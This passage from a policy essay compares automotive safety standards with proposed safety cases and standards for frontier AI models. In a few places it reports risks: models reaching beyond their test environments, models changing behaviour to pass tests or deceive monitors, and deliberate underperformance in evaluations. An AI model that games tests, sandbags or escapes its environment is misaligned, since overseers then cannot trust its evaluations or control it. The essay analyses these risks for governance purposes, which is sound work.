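Restricting a model to a narrow domain also gives little protection against people who ignore the restriction. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers may have to limit a safety case to specific applications, but add that the safety case may then have to explain how the developer will prevent other uses. A carmaker can use map data to stop a motorway system from switching on in a village, but an AI developer would have to recognise a forbidden purpose from the text of a request, and an attacker can disguise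 that purpose.

Khlaaf also warns against borrowing tools designed for random hardware failures. Engineers make this mistake if they apply ISO 26262's hardware target to a neural network.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) rejects the comparison most completely, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and the organisation around it. A highly accurate face recognition model can do serious harm if someone uses it to persecute a group, but aviation copes with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that product standards will never be sufficient and that many safety-critical applications should use simpler models.

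This is a strong argument against certifying a model in isolation, though Dobbe still wants more safety engineering. The argument is weaker for some risks the EU's Code of Practice covers. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, there is no carmaker or hospital between the model and the harm, so the model developer's safeguards are a large part of the system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, class such dangers as "upstream" because they do not depend on a specific application. Assessing only finished products would miss them.

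### Safety cases for frontier models

UL 4600 already calls for driverless car makers to produce safety cases, and frontier developers have begun to adopt them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such frameworks by December 2025.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. They sketch an example for a model that anyone with a free account can use:

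| Component | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | States when the argument holds | Valid until the model's gains exceed a buffer, which includes a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software |
| Objectives | Define "safe enough" | Less than a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Explain why the model meets the objectives | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such harm |
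| Evidence | Supports the arguments | Capability tests, reports by outside testers and forecasts of later gains |

The buffer partly addresses the objection about new abilities, because the developer has to write a new safety case once the model's abilities exceed it. This works only if the developer measures gains in ability correctly.

No operating record could demonstrate the objective, because by the 3/r rule, showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ per year with 95% confidence would take 30 million years without such an event. A carmaker can shorten a road test by driving 1,000 cars at once, because its target applies to each car. The target here applies to the whole deployment, so running more copies of the model doesn't shorten the test. The developer must therefore rely on the argument that the model is incapable of the harm.

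Buhl and colleagues expect that argument to stop working as models improve. They take three alternatives from Clymer and colleagues: that safeguards prevent the harm ("control"), that the model reliably behaves well ("trustworthiness"), or that other AI systems have checked it ("deference"). In 2024, no well-established method existed for supporting any of these. Several companies' models have now reached beyond their test environments, so developers can no longer easily argue that their models are unable to do so.

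*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a car design in which a supervisory layer takes over when the main driving software fails. A control argument resembles this design, but the comparison is limited because a pedestrian detector does not try to deceive its monitor. Buhl and colleagues warn that advanced models might change their behaviour to pass a test, which would make good test results weaker evidence of safety than they are for a car.

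### What these proposals borrow from driverless cars

Buhl and colleagues cite the driverless-car safety researcher Philip Koopman for the idea that developers should keep updating a safety case and track whether its claims remain true after release. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires measures for this purpose, called Safety Performance Indicators. AI developers could do the same. If a safety case assumed that a model's safeguards block 99% of requests for attack code, the developer could check the actual figure each week and reopen the case if the figure fell.

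Frontier AI researchers have also adapted safety case templates. Lee and colleagues describe a set written for autonomous vehicles and a later one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Their own patterns cover situations that older templates handled poorly, such as a supplier updating a model after the safety case is complete.

UL 4600 also lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). This weakness matters more for frontier models than for cars, because the human driver is a familiar benchmark for a car's safety, while no such benchmark exists for how much help with biological weapons a model may give. One of Lee and colleagues' patterns compares a new system with an existing one, but they acknowledge that often nobody certified the existing one.

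Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think frontier researchers have left out too much of the original practice. Aircraft engineers show how their decisions throughout the design reduced the danger, rather than relying only on the absence of crashes in tests. Frontier proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, although Buhl and colleagues briefly describe building the safety case during development. Under the fuller approach, a developer worried about biological weapons would explain what it removed from the training data, what safeguards it added later and what remaining risk it accepted.

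Feakins and colleagues also compare the capability levels that AI companies define themselves with ASILs, which are the same for every carmaker, and suggest that common standards would help. A common scale would at least let outsiders compare companies, but it would lack the experience that links the methods in ISO 26262 to safer conventional software. Habli, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote the McDermid paper and the study of language models in cars, so several of these arguments for learning from safety engineering come from the same group at York.

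Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence about risk. Safety cases drew similar criticism after the Nimrod crash. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This describes good practice fairly, but it does not show that companies in a commercial race would follow it.

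*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that reviewers from outside the company search for "defeaters", or reasons why a safety case's argument might be wrong. It found no standardised guidelines for how frontier developers should judge their confidence in a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) had reported that conventional safety cases were "floundering" when applied to machine learning, even in driverless cars.

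The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists further open questions, including how to word a safety case's main claim and whether future models could deliberately underperform in tests. It still wants researchers to start well before anyone can write a full safety case, because it expects many lessons to remain useful as the technology changes. That is a good reason to ask for safety cases now to organise evidence and find gaps, but regulators would be unwise to treat one as proof that a highly capable model is safe.

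### What standards experts told Oxford researchers

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, reports on 50 interviews with AI standards experts. Roberts and Ziosi sought views from people who write standards, people in competing groups such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. They asked about existing AI standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and which organisations should fill the gaps. Their case study was harmful bias in large language models.

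Interviewees thought that the main international standards bodies had strong reputations, robust procedures and a record of producing influential standards. They also valued the broad membership. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers. They saw four main weaknesses:

- **Adoption.** Few companies used the international AI standards, partly because consortia and government institutes publish competing documents.
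- **Value judgements.** Standards bodies are used to settling technical disagreements. One interviewee said that a standard based on a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain.
- **Participation.** One interviewee contrasted company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.
- **Speed.** ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. Efforts to include more people had slowed some work further, because newcomers reopened questions that were almost settled.

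Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies should leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster organisations and standardise "trailing-edge" problems that experts already understand. ISO could, for example, set out the steps for evaluating a model, while a consortium or government institute supplied and updated the tests. They also considered letting newer organisations take over completely, as happened with internet standards. But companies needed those standards to make their products work together, and they have less reason to agree on safety standards unless someone pushes them.

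The study was not designed to represent all of advanced AI, and it does not report how many interviewees held each view. Bias may also be a poor guide to the gravest risks, because countries disagree about what counts as fair hiring but would probably find it easier to agree that a model should not help someone make a nerve agent. However, the details in a public standard for testing whether a model can provide that help could be useful to an attacker.

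### Can an interim document keep up?

ISO published its first SOTIF document as a PAS in 2019 and replaced it with a full standard three and a half years later, so engineers had something to use in the meantime. This approach would help with frontier AI only if the interim document came out before its subject had changed too much.

ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months, or about three and a quarter years, from September 2021 to December 2024. OpenAI's main language model at the start was GPT-3. During those 39 months the company released GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1. If each counts as a generation, a new one arrived about every ten months. At that pace, other documents would compare as follows:

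| Document or procedure | Time | Model generations |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | 9 months | About 1 |
| Shortest ISO schedule | 18 months | About 2 |
| Longest ISO schedule | 36 months | Nearly 4 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 39 months | 4 |
| EN 18286, from first request to listing | 41 months | About 4 |

The number of model generations in the 39 months depends on how a generation is defined. Counting only whole version numbers gives one, GPT-4. A new generation also does not necessarily make a standard obsolete. A rule requiring developers to explain gaps in their data would apply equally to GPT-3 and o1, while a particular test of hacking ability might be too easy within a year. Value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 barely covers, became much more important to carmakers once they considered putting language models in cars.

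An early interim document is therefore worth having if it is general or easy to revise. Europe already has one, the Code of Practice. A PAS would be slower, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's faster procedures involve less scrutiny and could make the result easier for companies to capture.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could combine flexibility with firmer rules by using safety cases for the most capable models, learning which practices work, and turning those into specific rules for later models of similar ability. ISO did something comparable when it extended its SOTIF guidance from driver assistance to more automated cars. But the rules would always come after the first models with a given ability, so regulators would still have to rely on the developer's own argument that those first models are safe.

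### Splitting off the hard part

Putting SOTIF in its own document kept it from delaying ISO 26262. JTC 21 likewise finished its quality management standard before the harder ones.

This lesson is riskier for frontier models because the part that is easier to standardize covers less of the danger. A standard for preventing brake malfunctions makes a car safer even if it doesn't cover camera errors. Standards bodies could probably agree fairly soon on how developers should keep records, assign responsibilities and protect their systems from theft, but a company could follow all of those rules and still release a model that helps people attack power stations.

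Customers might also assume the finished part covers everything, as a car buyer could by asking a supplier only for ISO 26262. A split makes sense for frontier AI if another instrument covers the remaining risks, as the Code does in the EU, and if the standard clearly states what it leaves out. Feakins and colleagues, however, object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of a model's development, because decisions in one stage affect the risks in the next.

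### Keeping legal deadlines apart from unwritten standards

ISO 26262 and the 2019 SOTIF document already existed when UN Regulation 157 referred to them. ISO/PAS 8800 was almost nine months late, but no carmaker had a legal deadline that depended on it. In contrast, lawmakers set a start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules before the standards existed, and had to postpone it.

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model maker Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They concluded that companies would have about six months to apply the standards but needed at least 12. The estimate is not neutral, because companies have an interest in asking for more time and Kilian runs a firm that tests AI systems. If it is right, postponing the first high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 has not fully solved the problem.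 Companies needed the standards by 2 December 2026, and in late October all but one of the standards were still under development.

The duties for frontier models avoided this problem, because companies could use the Code to show compliance without a harmonised standard. Lawmakers elsewhere could copy this by setting the duty first and accepting other evidence until a standard is ready.

Policymakers should be more cautious about delaying a duty until a standard appears. Companies draft much of the standard, so the delay would give them a reason to work slowly. A fixed date would remove that reason, and a temporary way to comply would let companies meet the duty if the standard is late, though regulators would then need enough expertise to judge evidence without a standard.

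### Dividing duties between maker and builder

Carmakers are used to dividing safety work with suppliers. ISO 26262 covers the whole "item", its term for a function at vehicle level. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* shows how engineers pass safety requirements down from the item to the AI inside it. A carmaker can then put those requirements in a purchase contract.

Developers build a frontier model before anyone has defined the item it will be part of, so they cannot know every requirement that a hospital, bank or carmaker will later have. The buyers also have less bargaining power. Roberts and Ziosi note that in some industries a few large customers can make suppliers get certified, but AI companies sell to so many sectors that each customer has little influence.

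Even a capable buyer may not be able to do its share. A carmaker could fine-tune a language model it buys, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* cites research in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless material, such as mathematical symbols, had unintended effects. According to Lee and colleagues, the supplier may also update the model without notice, so that the system differs from the one the buyer assessed.

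Duties can still be divided between the model's maker and its buyer, but frontier standards cannot leave the details to contracts as much as carmakers do. The standards could require the maker to keep a tested version available for a stated period, announce changes in advance and share relevant test results. The buyer would test the model in its own product. For misuse through the maker's own chatbot, there is no separate buyer, so the maker has to do the buyer's job as well.

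### Finding independent experts first

The automotive evidence for this lesson is weak because outsiders cannot tell how much independent expertise improved ISO's documents. JTC 21 provides clearer evidence. Its secretariat said inexperience with drafting was one cause of delay, and one of the Oxford interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

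Independent experts are harder to find for frontier AI than for cars, which universities and testing firms can at least buy and drive. Buhl and colleagues expect expertise on frontier models to remain concentrated in the few companies that build them, and some of that knowledge may be hard to convey even when the companies share information. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several of these companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work.

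Government institutes such as UK AISI are the most promising source of independent expertise, since they already study frontier models and work with AI companies on safety cases. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak. Building those links takes time, so standards bodies should start before they receive a formal request. A newcomer recruited on the first day of a 36-month project could need 18 months before they can contribute with confidence.
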